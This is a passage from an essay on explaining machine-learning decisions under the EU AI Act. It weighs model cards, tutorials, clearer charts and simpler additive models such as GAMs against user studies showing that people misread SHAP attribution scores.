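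The proposal is for providers to supply cards under Article 13 and for deployers to use them in explanations under Article 86. The first half is more convincing. If hardly any data scientists can describe the score axis of a SHAP chart, a provider who supplies only the chart will struggle to argue that doctors can interpret it. A card would provide only part of the explanation Article 86 requires, because it describes the model and not the procedure around it, such as whether a bank employee reviewed the decision.

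European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for the Act. Once the EU publishes their references in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards may therefore do more than the Act's articles to determine whether providers have to explain the limits of attribution scores.

### Training, better charts and simpler models

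Training is the most obvious alternative to cards. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten practitioners who tried an explanation tool. Most used it successfully but struggled with background concepts, such as how likely each outcome is before considering the features. The paper argues that every such tool should come with a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced users.

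Tutorials alone have not prevented misreadings. Kaur and colleagues gave participants a tutorial, as did Naqvi and colleagues, but many participants still didn't know what the scores meant. Neither study included a group without a tutorial, so the tutorials may have helped somewhat. They were also short, with Naqvi's novices spending roughly eight minutes on theirs and the experts about six. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants with a technical background better understood what explanations showed, but not what they left out. A tutorial on reading the bars may therefore need separate exercises on the conclusions that the bars don't support.

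Clearer charts could increase misreadings if they only make scores easier to read. Xuan and colleagues found that the explanations people understood best were the ones they over-interpreted most. They suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. In Naqvi's study, novices liked simple bar charts, but experts called them too simplistic and preferred denser plots, which novices often misread at first.

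Replacing the model has better experimental support. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who saw charts of a GAM answered questions about them more accurately than people who saw SHAP charts of a more complex model, and found the task less demanding. They were also more suspicious of the model when the researchers had rearranged the feature names. The two models were almost equally accurate (90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the other). Because a GAM is additive, its curve for age shows exactly how the model's output changes with age, before any final conversion to a probability.

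People can still misread a transparent model. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues used a logistic regression and a small decision tree, both simple enough to show in full, and people still over-interpreted the explanations. When participants saw the model itself, only half judged a statement about it correctly. In the earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, one participant noticed that the GAM's curve peaked at 38, the age the researchers had planted, and decided it "makes sense". A GAM can also discriminate through proxies, even if people read every curve correctly.
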